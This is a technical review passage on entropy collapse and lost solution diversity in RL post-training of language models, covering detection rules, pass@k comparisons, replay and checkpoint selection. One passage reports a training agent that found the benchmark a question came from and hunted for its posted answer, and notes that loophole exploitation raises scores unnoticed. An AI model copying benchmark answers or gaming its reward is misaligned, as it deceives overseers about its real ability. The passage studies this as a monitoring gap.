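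How fast entropy falls depends partly on the algorithm. GRPO typically makes several updates from each batch of answers, and it lost nearly 90% of its entropy in Petrenko and colleagues' experiments. RLOO, a similar algorithm that they ran with one update per batch, lost considerably less. GRPO also uses clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, usually 20%. The upper limit mostly affects unlikely tokens, because their probabilities can easily grow by 20%. A variant called DAPO raises this limit to 28%, so rare but correct tokens can gain more from each batch, which helps preserve entropy.

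A rounding error can cancel this benefit. Some common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before comparing the new policy with the old one. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this makes the ratio between new and old probabilities too high on average, so tokens reach the upper clipping limit too soon. The rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when they removed it and also switched to a more precise number format for training, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing. They suggest that some reported cases of entropy collapse were artefacts of numerical precision, so it makes sense to rule this out before blaming an unexpected fall on the reward or the task.

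### A rule for detecting collapse

Entropy falls during successful training, so a fall alone is an unreliable warning sign, and reacting to every fall can cause problems. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. In the next two versions, entropy exploded instead, and raising the upper clipping limit was not enough on its own to fix the version after those.

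Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more selective rule in *Long-MDR*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Lost variety matters more in such long tasks because the effect compounds with each decision. If an agent takes its most likely option 80% of the time, it will do so at all of 20 decisions in about 1% of attempts, but if it takes that option 95% of the time, the figure rises to about 36%.

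Their rule identifies collapse when entropy has dropped sharply and the score has stopped moving. Let $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ be the averages of entropy and answer score over a window of $w$ updates ending at update $u$. The rule triggers when

$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad \text{and} \quad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

for several checks in a row. The score is a judge's rating of the answer, without the bonuses and penalties that the training reward adds for habits such as repeating a search. Tai and colleagues do not publish the window length, the number of checks or the two thresholds, so other teams must choose their own.

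When the rule triggers, training returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse, because that checkpoint still samples options that the collapsed policy has almost entirely lost. Training then resumes with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards the policy for spreading probability more evenly across actions.

In the main run, the rescue resumed from step 20. By step 25, entropy had recovered, and accuracy on validation questions was higher than in the original continuation. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from a single rescue over five steps that changed the learning rate and the entropy bonus together. The size of the gain is also hard to judge, because the resumed run scored 42.3% with 75 rounds of tool use, but the paper does not state how many rounds the original continuation had in its validation tests. The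 limit may matter a lot, since the final model scored 35.7% on the same benchmark in a formal test with 50 rounds, although that test also blocked access to public answer pages.

### Where the rule fails

A plateau can also mean that the policy has solved the task. If an agent already answers 98% of its training questions correctly, its score can hardly rise, but its entropy may keep falling as it settles on one way of answering. The rule would then trigger a rollback that wastes computation. A useful check before rolling back is whether the reference policy can sometimes solve the tasks that the trained policy still fails. If it can, the trained policy has probably lost something useful.

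The rollback can also be a test. If the resumed run passes the old plateau, the policy had more to learn. If it returns to the same score, the test gives no evidence that the lost entropy was limiting it. A fair test also continues the original run for the same number of extra steps, which is slow for an agent like this one. From step 6 onwards, collecting the attempts for each step took 25 minutes on average, so five extra steps would add about two hours, not counting the updates.

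The opposite error is more dangerous. When a policy collapses into exploiting a reward loophole, its score rises, so the rule never triggers. Tai and colleagues give an example of how this could start. During training, their agent had to count the red life rings beside a hotel pool. One search turned up the benchmark the question came from, and the agent then visited several sites looking for the question and its answer. It eventually found the hotel through an ordinary image search and answered correctly. If it had copied the answer instead, its score would have been just as high, and training would have reinforced the copying.

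The rule can also miss a slow decline. In the example log, a steady fall in entropy from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps is about 0.005 per 10 steps, so with a 10-step window and a threshold of 0.01, the rule would never trigger, even though entropy fell by 63%. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference policy, as well as with recent steps, catches this kind of decline.

| Entropy | Score | Possible explanations | Does the rule trigger? |
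|---|---|---|---|
| Falling fast | Level | The policy is stuck, or it has solved the task | Yes |
| Falling fast | Rising | The policy is learning well, or it is exploiting a loophole | No |
| Falling slowly | Level | The policy is gradually losing options, or it has solved the task | Only with a long window or a low threshold |
| Steady | Level or falling | The task is too hard, or the reasoning has stopped responding to it | No |

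Researchers also disagree about when to act. Petrenko and colleagues argue for controlling entropy throughout training, because policies that lost it early ended up less accurate. Tai and colleagues prefer to wait, arguing that early training already has plenty of exploration and that extra pressure to explore can stop a policy from building on its first successes. Neither study compares the two approaches directly. Frequent checkpoints make waiting less risky, because a rollback can only recover options the policy still had at the checkpoint.

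### When entropy is steady but the reasoning ignores the task

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe template collapse, a failure that entropy cannot detect. They trained language-model agents on tasks that included box-pushing puzzles, mathematics and online shopping. In some runs, the model's reasoning remained varied but depended less and less on the particular problem.

Let $X$ be the input, which is everything the model has seen so far, and let $Z$ be the reasoning it writes next. The total variety of its reasoning across all inputs splits into two parts:

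$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z \mid X)$, the part that ordinary entropy monitoring tracks, measures the variety among repeated attempts at the same input. $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information between the input and the reasoning, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input.

Suppose there are 64 puzzles. One model has eight pieces of reasoning for each puzzle, none shared between puzzles, and uses them equally often. Another model has only eight pieces in total and picks one at random regardless of the puzzle.

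| | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pieces of reasoning for each puzzle | 2.08 | 4.16 | 6.24 |
| The same eight for every puzzle | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |

A dashboard that shows only $H(Z \mid X)$ gives the same figure for both models, although the second ignores the puzzle completely.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a retrieval test. They take a batch of prompts and several pieces of reasoning for each one. For every piece of reasoning, they calculate the probability the model assigns to it after each prompt in the batch, then check whether the prompt that makes it most probable is the one that produced it. If the reasoning ignored the input, the test would pick the right prompt about 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts and 12.5% of the time with eight, so results from different batch sizes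 are not directly comparable.

They also use a continuous version, which measures how much more probable the reasoning is after its own prompt than after a random prompt from the batch. Both versions use the model being trained instead of a separate judge.

In their unfiltered training runs, the retrieval score fell well before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the rank correlation with task success was +0.39 for the best version of the mutual-information estimate and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the runs exactly by task success, and 0 would mean that its ranking was unrelated to task success.

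This supports logging mutual information, but +0.39 is too weak to judge an individual run by. In one set of 3-billion-parameter models trained on the box puzzles, the model with the highest retrieval score (0.91) had the lowest peak success rate (16%), and the model with the lowest score (0.36) had the highest peak success rate (45%). A high retrieval score shows only that the reasoning is recognisably about its input, which a model could achieve by copying the question into its first sentence and then reasoning badly.

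### Why templates take over

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns nearly the same reward. The advantages on those prompts are close to zero, so the reward does little to favor one line of reasoning over another. The researchers prove that the reward's part of the update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward. The other parts of the training objective, usually an entropy bonus and a penalty for straying from the reference policy, still act at full strength, and neither depends on whether the reasoning fits the prompt.

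To test the explanation, they trained four models on the box puzzles. At every step, each model used only a quarter of the prompts, selected by how much the rewards varied.

| Prompts used for training | Success rate | Mutual-information estimate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most varied rewards | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
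| Least varied rewards | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Training on prompts with little variation in reward roughly halved the success rate and weakened the link between reasoning and input. Entropy would have been misleading, since it was higher in the bottom quarter by reward variation than in the second.

The experiment supports the claim that varied rewards matter, but the role of the entropy bonus and the penalty is less certain. In other runs in the same paper, models with extra entropy or penalty terms kept a stable mutual-information estimate, while the baseline's fell sharply. Still, if someone strengthens the entropy bonus in response to a collapse, as Tai and colleagues do, it makes sense to check that the restored variety still depends on the task.

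As a remedy, *RAGEN-2* ranks the prompts at each step by how much their rewards vary, and trains only on the top ones that together account for 90% of the total variance. With one common algorithm, this raised the best success rate on the box puzzles from 12.9% to 28.9%. The average gain over four tasks was 6.9 percentage points, although results did not improve on a mathematics task that the model had nearly mastered. The method works best when some prompts have much more varied rewards than others. It did worse than ordinary training on one navigation task where the variation was similar across prompts. Wang and colleagues also warn that aggressive filtering may reduce exploration, because the model stops learning from many of its prompts.

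### What preserving entropy achieves

Petrenko and colleagues tested two ways of keeping entropy near its starting level throughout training. REPO adjusts the advantages so that rare tokens in correct answers get more credit and, on average, rare tokens in wrong answers get a smaller penalty. The adjustment doubles in strength whenever entropy is below its starting level, halves whenever entropy is above it, and can reverse if entropy climbs too far. ADAPO instead raises or lowers DAPO's upper clipping limit.

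REPO scored higher than GRPO, the algorithm it modifies, and ADAPO scored higher than DAPO. The link between entropy during training and final accuracy was stronger on AppWorld than on competition mathematics, possibly because the developers of the starting model had already trained it heavily on similar mathematics.

However, the best AppWorld result came from RLOO, which had no explicit entropy control. Trained with RLOO and the more precise number format, a 32-billion-parameter model completed 79% of the standard test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. Making only one update per batch and avoiding rounding errors may therefore be enough without such control. Too much entropy can also be harmful. DAPO's entropy sometimes rose out of control in these experiments, and Wang and colleagues found that pushing entropy too high made training unstable and ruined performance.

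Some methods meant to encourage exploration can have the opposite effect. *Reasoning with Exploration* gives extra advantage to high-entropy tokens. When Hao and colleagues tested two methods of this type, entropy fell faster than with plain GRPO once it had started to decline. High-entropy tokens change the most in each update, so giving them more weight speeds up whatever change is already under way. A team that adds an exploration bonus should check that entropy responds as intended.

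The clearest hidden harm appeared when Petrenko and colleagues trained the same model on a second task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either mathematics or AppWorld, then continued training the best checkpoint on the other task. The models trained with GRPO did poorly in the second stage. Those trained with DAPO, and especially REPO, began the second stage with plenty of entropy and continued to explore. Averaged over three runs, the pattern was the same whichever task came first.

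A score on the first task could not have revealed this damage, because the model had lost some of its ability to learn something else. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause, because each model seems to have been trained with the same algorithm in both stages. GRPO may have done badly partly because it was still reducing exploration in the second stage. Training all the models with one algorithm in the second stage would separate that effect from the damage done in the first.

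Whether the loss is harmful depends on how the model will be used next. If a team will deploy a checkpoint without training it again, losing the ability to learn a second task does no harm. If the checkpoint is a starting point for later training, the loss could outweigh a gain of a few points on the current task. The team can measure this loss by briefly training both the new checkpoint and the reference policy on an unrelated task, with the same algorithm and budget, and comparing how much each improves. The second task does not need to be large, since AppWorld's training set has only 90 problems.

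## Finding the options a policy no longer takes

A policy can stop using a correct solution without any change in its training score. To find such losses, a tester runs the trained policy and the reference policy many times on the same tasks and compares their solutions. The results are hard to interpret, because a solution that never appears may just be rare, and a policy that never starts a solution may still be able to finish it when given the first steps.

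### How many attempts it takes to see a rare option

If a policy takes an option with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that the option never appears in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A tester therefore needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an option that the policy takes 1% of the time, and about 3,000 for one it takes 0.1% of the time. If an option never appears in $n$ attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about $3/n$.

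| Attempts without seeing the option | Probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 320 | 0.93% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

An option that is absent from 320 attempts could still turn up about 90 times a day in an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day. Checking for many options takes more attempts, because each option is another chance to miss something. A tester needs about 300 attempts to be 95% confident of seeing a single option that the policy takes 1% of the time, and about 600 to be 95% confident of seeing all of 20 such options.

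Sampling settings can also hide options that the model still has. Many systems use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens and chooses among those that make up, say, 90% of the probability. An option that begins with a discarded token will never appear, however many attempts the tester makes, even though the model still gives it some probability. The deployment settings are right for predicting what an agent will do, but finding out which options the model has retained requires sampling without the cut-off.

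Some options are too rare to find by plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A one-in-a-million output would take about 3 million attempts to find. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) propose pausing partway through a batch of answers and moving the remaining effort to the partial answers that look most likely to reach the target. They designed the method to find rare failures, but in principle it could also be used to look for a fallback that the policy rarely uses.

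A tester who already has an example of the missing option does not need to sample. The model's token probabilities give the probability of that exact text. This is only a lower bound on the probability of the option, because the policy could express the same solution in many other ways.

### When the base model overtakes the trained one

Most studies of lost options in language models use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a question is correct. The usual estimate, which Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, starts from a larger number of attempts $n$, of which $c$ are correct:

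$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that $k$ of those attempts, chosen at random, include a correct one. The benchmark score is the average of this chance over all questions.

A trained policy can solve more questions than its base model when each gets one attempt, but fewer when each gets many. Suppose a base model solves each of ten questions on 5% of attempts. After training, the policy solves five of them on 60% of attempts and never solves the rest. With one attempt per question, the trained policy solves 30% of the questions on average and the base model solves 5%. But the trained policy can never solve more than half the questions, and the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts per question.

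In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues report real cases of this. They compared ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an unusually long run of RLVR, with the model it started from. In one task, leg_counting, the model has to give the total number of legs in a group of animals.

| Attempts per question | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 30% |
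| 16 | 16% | 30% |
| 128 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The trained model solved no new questions after its second attempt, while the base model kept solving more. The scores mostly move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests that the set has about 50 questions and that the final gap is about five questions.

This loss is harmless in most uses, because the trained model is better for anyone who makes fewer than 128 attempts at a problem, and nobody would make 1,024 attempts at a question about counting legs. The loss could be serious in theorem proving or program search, where a checker can pick out one success from thousands of failures.

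Some successes at large $k$ are also luck, because most checkers look only at the final answer. On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL solved 83.3%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would include the right answer to any given question more than 99.9% of the time. The base model's lead is therefore weak evidence that it can solve more of the problems by reasoning. Tu, Wu and colleagues point out that measures requiring valid reasoning as well as a correct answer often show larger gains from training (*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2025).

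Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) explains that base models tend to write longer and less disciplined reasoning, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers. This can create a false crossing or hide a real one. Both models should therefore answer the same questions, with a limit that few answers reach. They should also get the same number of attempts. Tu and colleagues found that many published comparisons gave the trained model more, and that several well-known gains shrank or vanished once the numbers of attempts were equal.

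### What training keeps, gains and loses

Two models can have the same pass@k but solve different questions. In one of Wu, Xuan and colleagues' comparisons, a base model and its trained version each solved 12 questions in a language test, but they had only 10 in common. The researchers therefore sort questions by which model solved them at least once. The table shows the counts for a later version of ProRL across all their benchmarks, in mathematics and other areas.

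| | Trained model solves it | Trained model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solves it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Base model doesn't | 48 | 793 |

The trained model still solved 93% of the questions the base model solved, and it lost between three and four questions for every one it gained. Across six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, retention was between 93% and 99%, and every model lost more questions than it gained.

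Part of this turnover is chance. If a policy solves a question once in every $n$ attempts on average, then in nearly half of all pairs of $n$-attempt batches from that same policy, one batch will include a solution and the other won't. On average, chance produces as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain 175 losses against 48 gains. It could easily explain the result for one of the 14-billion-parameter models, which lost 23 questions and gained 16. Testing the reference policy twice shows how much turnover to expect from chance alone.

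Training also made some problems practical to solve. On graph-colouring puzzles with 20 points, the base model solved none at the first attempt and 90% after 4,096 attempts. ProRL solved 88% at the first attempt and all of them within eight attempts. Some such gains may come from formatting, because ProRL had trained on the same family of tasks and the base model often wrote its answers in a form the checker rejected. Wu, Xuan and colleagues did correct the common formatting mismatches before scoring.

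Researchers disagree about what happens as training continues. Wu, Xuan and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training. On a set of olympiad problems, its pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. At step 30, the model had lost 22 of the problems the starting model could solve and gained 13 new ones, but by step 300 it had lost 61 and gained 5. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also reports that training brings some unsolved problems within reach but that losses increasingly offset these gains. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt accuracy kept climbing.

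Yao and colleagues argue for the opposite order, with losses first and a possible recovery later. In their analysis, training changes the raw score behind an option's probability by an amount proportional to

$$\pi(v)\,\big[A(v) - \bar A\big]$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the option's current probability, $A(v)$ is its advantage and $\bar A$ is the policy's average advantage. Suppose a common method works 60% of the time, a rare one works 90% of the time, and the policy also makes many hopeless attempts. Early on, the average is low, so the common method gets a strong push, while the rare one gets little because its probability is tiny. Once the common method dominates, the average success rate approaches 60% and that push fades. The rare method is still 30 percentage points better than average, so it keeps growing and eventually takes over.

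This recovery requires the rare method to be better than the common one. Longer training doesn't restore an equally good alternative, because the common method is still reinforced more. Yao and colleagues demonstrate recovery on a toy problem with three actions, in which the neglected action has the highest reward. Recovery may also take too long to matter if the rare method almost never appears in a batch.

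Their results on a real 7-billion-parameter model are mixed. After GRPO training, pass@256 was higher than the base model's on one benchmark, the same on three and lower on one (90.6%, down from 100%). A variant that learned only from below-average answers matched or beat the base model on all five. They compared the algorithms at the end of training, which doesn't directly test the predicted recovery.

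*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes the stronger claim that every gain in single-attempt accuracy lowers pass@k. But a proof by Wu, Xuan and colleagues shows that the reward itself doesn't require this. An ideal update would multiply the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which raises single-attempt accuracy and cannot lower pass@k for any $k$. Real training falls short because it learns from a limited number of samples and uses the same network for every question. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests treating questions differently by difficulty, because concentrating on one answer helps on easy questions, but the model needs to keep exploring on those it can barely solve.

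The training method also matters. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained one base model on the same dataset with either fine-tuning on worked solutions or the reinforcement-learning algorithm DAPO. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%.

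### Separating variety from accuracy

Pass@k measures whether a policy finds any solution, not how many it can find. The obvious alternative is to count the distinct correct solutions in a fixed number of attempts, but this count also rises with accuracy. If $P$ is the chance that an attempt is correct and $q_c$ is solution $c$'s share of the correct attempts, the expected number of distinct solutions in $K$ attempts is

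$$\sum_c \big[1 - (1 - P q_c)^K\big]$$

Suppose a question has two solutions. Before training, the policy is right 20% of the time, and its correct answers are split equally between the two solutions. After training, it is always right but uses one solution 90% of the time. The expected number of different solutions it finds in eight attempts rises from 1.14 to 1.57, although the policy has become much less varied.

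d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this problem with pairwise correct-mode diversity, the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers are different solutions:

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

In this example, it falls from 0.5 to $1 - 0.9^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.18$. A policy that always gives the same solution scores 0, and one that spreads its answers evenly over $m$ solutions scores $1 - 1/m$.

Pairwise diversity can be computed only for questions that the policy answers correctly at least twice, so new questions enter the average as the policy improves, which can distort the trend. Comparing checkpoints on the same questions avoids this. The score also barely changes when a rare option disappears. If a fallback accounts for 1% of correct answers and is then lost, the score falls only from 0.02 to 0, even if the fallback was the only solution that would work in an emergency. Finding that kind of loss requires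 looking for the particular option.

### ModeBench

To measure variety, a tester must decide when two answers count as different. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of tasks on which a program makes that decision as it checks each answer. The tasks are graph colouring, number puzzles, Python programming, algebra and choosing ingredients under constraints. In the number puzzles and algebra, two solutions count as different if they reach the same result by different steps. In graph colouring and the ingredient task, the final answers must differ.

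They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each of the five tasks with three algorithms. Pairwise diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest drop was in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 after training with one of the algorithms.

They also tested seven commercial and open models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the three easiest levels, these models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, with an average pairwise diversity of 0.232. Among models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the most varied had a diversity of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% correctly.

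GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 1,024 attempts at the third-level graph puzzles correctly, but eight attempts at a puzzle produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. More attempts added little variety. In Python, where a problem typically had several hundred valid solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four different solutions.

These results show that highly accurate models can be very repetitive, but d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier checkpoints of these models to compare, so they couldn't tell whether reinforcement learning caused the repetition. The repetition doesn't harm someone who needs only one valid colouring. A user who wants a choice of solutions, or a system that needs a backup, could combine answers from two different models, which together found more solutions than either did alone. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely,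 also increased variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

### Keeping solutions by replaying them

An option disappears partly because training reinforces only what the policy currently samples. d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy is to save one correct example of each solution the first time it appears and keep training on the saved examples. For a question with a set of saved solutions $B$, the method adds this term to the quantity that training minimises:

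$$-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c \in B} \frac{\ln \pi(e_c)}{|e_c|}$$

Here $e_c$ is the saved example of solution $c$, $|e_c|$ is its length in tokens and $\pi(e_c)$ is the probability the policy gives it. Every saved solution has equal weight, whether the policy found it once or a thousand times. This breaks the loop in which the most common solution gets the most practice.

Re:Max adds replay to an existing algorithm, MaxRL. On a model with half a billion parameters, its pass@8 was 90% higher than that of a standard GRPO variant, and its effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as high. Some of that difference comes from using MaxRL instead of GRPO, but adding replay alone also improved average accuracy and diversity at all three difficulty levels tested.

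Equal weighting is important for variety. When d'Aliberti and colleagues replayed solutions in proportion to how often the policy had found them, rather than equally, the model recovered about 0.6 fewer colourings per graph puzzle. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting model generally reduced accuracy more than replay did for the same diversity, but it worked better than replay on the Python and ingredient tasks, where the starting model's outputs were already varied.

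To test whether the extra solutions were useful, researchers had each model produce eight answers, then removed something from the task, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left. This is close to a direct test of harm because it measures whether the policy has a fallback when circumstances change.

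Replay can keep only solutions that the policy has already found, so it needs to start before they disappear. It also requires a reliable way to tell solutions apart. If the checker wrongly accepts an answer, replay will preserve it just as it would a correct solution. The training experiments used models with at most 3 billion parameters.

### Suppressed or lost?

A policy may stop producing a solution because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer complete it. If the policy could still complete the solution once it has started, the option is suppressed rather than lost, and recovering it may not require retraining.

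Zhou and Li (2026) separate these cases in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers, each used once, to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the solutions include 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Both have the same opening (the first number and operation), "4 ×". A program can list every solution, so solution coverage can be measured exactly.

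The chance of solving a puzzle through a given opening $b$ is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{solve through } b) = P(\text{start with } b) \times P(\text{finish correctly} \mid b)$$

Zhou and Li call these access and execution. To measure execution, they wrote the opening for the model, with text such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it continue. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and tested it after 275 steps. Without a supplied opening, the model solved puzzles through the chosen openings on 1.8% of attempts, compared with 21.2% when the opening was supplied.

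The increase alone doesn't prove that the model was still able to finish these solutions, since supplying an opening always removes the chance of not choosing it. Stronger evidence is that the model did three times as well as picking a continuation at random, which would reach the target only about 7% of the time. It also did better than the checkpoint from step 50, which finished 11.3% of the time from a supplied opening. Training had made the model better at completing these solutions but less likely to start them.

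In known correct solutions, the tokens before the first operation also lost the most probability. Zhou and Li used a program to write 1,530 correct solutions and scored them at steps 25 and 275. Before the first operation, the log-probability fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token, which makes each token about 90 times less likely. After it, the log-probability fell by 0.28 nats per token, a factor of 1.3. The first drop is 16 times the second, compared with 11 times in a separate public series of checkpoints trained with GRPO. Some of the larger drop may come from the program's wording rather than its choice of opening, so the supplied-opening test is stronger evidence.

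Not every missing option is easy to recover, and the ones that recovered best were those the policy had once used regularly. The researchers found 28 openings that the model had used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. Given these openings, the late model finished correctly 52.9% of the time, about as often as the early one. Given a broader set of 276 openings that it never used, the late model finished correctly only 8.7% of the time. Chance does not explain the absences, because 336 of the 337 openings missing from one batch of 512 attempts were also missing from a second batch.

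The same test works on ordinary mathematics questions, although nobody can list every solution to them. Zhou and Li collected first calculations that a base model used but its trained version never used in 64 attempts. When they supplied one of these, the trained model reached a correct answer 85% of the time on the school-level benchmark GSM8K and 71% on the harder MATH500. These figures are less informative than the Countdown results, because the trained model might have solved many of the questions from almost any starting point. In a longer version of the Countdown test, the trained model's advantage shrank as more steps remained, so an agent on a long task may well lose the ability to complete an option as well as the tendency to start it.

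For an agent that uses software tools, the equivalent test is to take the first step of the missing approach and let the agent continue. For example, if an agent has stopped reading error logs before editing code, a tester can open the log and see whether the agent uses it well.

### Reopening suppressed options

If a policy can still finish certain solutions but no longer starts them, changing how its attempts begin should bring some of them back. Zhou and Li tried several ways of changing the beginning on 100 puzzles, with 64 attempts at each puzzle.

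| Method | Accuracy with one attempt | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Step 275, unchanged | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Raise the sampling temperature | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Blend some layers with step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the attempts from step 50 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Blending averages the parameters of the two checkpoints, in this case only in layers 20 to 28. It raised coverage by 37% with no measurable loss of accuracy and no further training, but the blended model still found only 15% of the solutions. Splitting the attempts between checkpoints found more solutions, but it lowered the average accuracy of each attempt because the early checkpoint was much less accurate.

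Preventing the loss may work better than repairing it. Fine-tuning the GRPO series' starting model on several solutions per puzzle gave 70.9% coverage and 33.3% accuracy with one attempt, while the last GRPO checkpoint had 26.8% coverage and 42.9% accuracy. Later reinforcement learning may still remove this variety. When Zhou and Li trained the fine-tuned model further with ordinary GRPO, its policy entropy fell to a very low level.

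### Choosing a checkpoint

The PPO run also shows how to use these measurements to choose between saved checkpoints. For each checkpoint, the table gives the share of 150 puzzles solved with different numbers of attempts and the solution coverage in 320 attempts.

| Checkpoint | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
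| Step 25 | 0.005 | 0.218 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 75 | 0.129 | 0.482 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Step 150 is the best choice for a single attempt, solving 32.3% of the puzzles compared with 5.1% for step 50. With 256 attempts, step 50 is the best choice, solving 59.6% compared with 45.7% for step 150. Step 50 even solves more puzzles in 64 attempts than step 150 does in 256. Step 275 is worse than step 150 in every column, though some of the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

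Whether a policy seems to have narrowed depends heavily on which policy it is compared with. Step 275 has slightly higher coverage than the base model and solves more puzzles at every number of attempts, but it has lost two-thirds of the coverage it had at step 50. The base model is a misleading reference here because fewer than 3% of its answers were in the required format, so early training made many solutions usable for the first time. The paper's table is the better source for checking these figures, because the text describes a more than fiftyfold gain in single-attempt accuracy between steps 50 and 275, while the table shows less than a sixfold one.

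Switching from one attempt with step 150 to 64 attempts with step 50 solves another 17.7% of puzzles but takes 63 more attempts on each puzzle, or about 356 extra attempts for each additional puzzle solved. The switch is worthwhile if a solution is worth more than those 356 attempts. Stopping at the first success would reduce the number of attempts, as would trying step 150 first and using step 50 only when it fails.

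All of this assumes a way to recognise correct answers, which in Countdown takes only simple arithmetic. If an application has no checker, a single success among 256 attempts is useless, and step 150 is the better choice because its individual answers are more reliable.

The best checkpoint may also be an intermediate one. On a separate set of 300 puzzles, Zhou and Li tested eight checkpoints from the public GRPO series. Between steps 25 and 100, single-attempt accuracy rose from 14.2% to 32.1%, while pass@64 stayed at about 70% and coverage rose slightly. By step 450, accuracy had risen to 51.6%, but pass@64 had fallen to 66.3% and coverage was a third lower than at step 100. A team that saved only the first and last checkpoints would have had to choose between accuracy and variety, and would have missed step 100, where accuracy had more than doubled with almost no loss of variety.

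## Measuring how far ahead a policy plans

A policy can keep all its options and still choose badly among them because it ignores later consequences. The discount factor used in training doesn't reliably indicate how far ahead a policy looks, as Cooper and Velasquez showed with their agents, and most neural-network policies have no search-depth setting. A tester therefore has to infer the planning horizon from the policy's choices or, with more access, from its reasoning text and internal activity.

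A policy's horizon can be short in two ways. Some policies give later rewards less weight, as with a low discount factor, but will still wait for a large enough reward. Others ignore everything beyond a certain number of steps, so no reward after that point can change their choice, whatever its size.

### Choosing between sooner and later

The simplest test only requires putting the policy in a situation and watching what it does. The tester offers a reward of 1 now or 2 after $d$ steps, and increases $d$ until the policy switches to the sooner reward. A policy with discount factor $\gamma$ is indifferent when $2\gamma^d = 1$, which gives

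$$d = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \gamma}$$

This is 6.6 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 69 steps when it is 0.99. Repeating the test with a larger later reward shows which kind of limit the policy has:

| Policy | Switches at, when the later reward is 2 | Switches at, when the later reward is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 7 steps | 14 steps |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 69 steps | 138 steps |
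| No discounting, but looks only 6 steps ahead | 7 steps | 7 steps |

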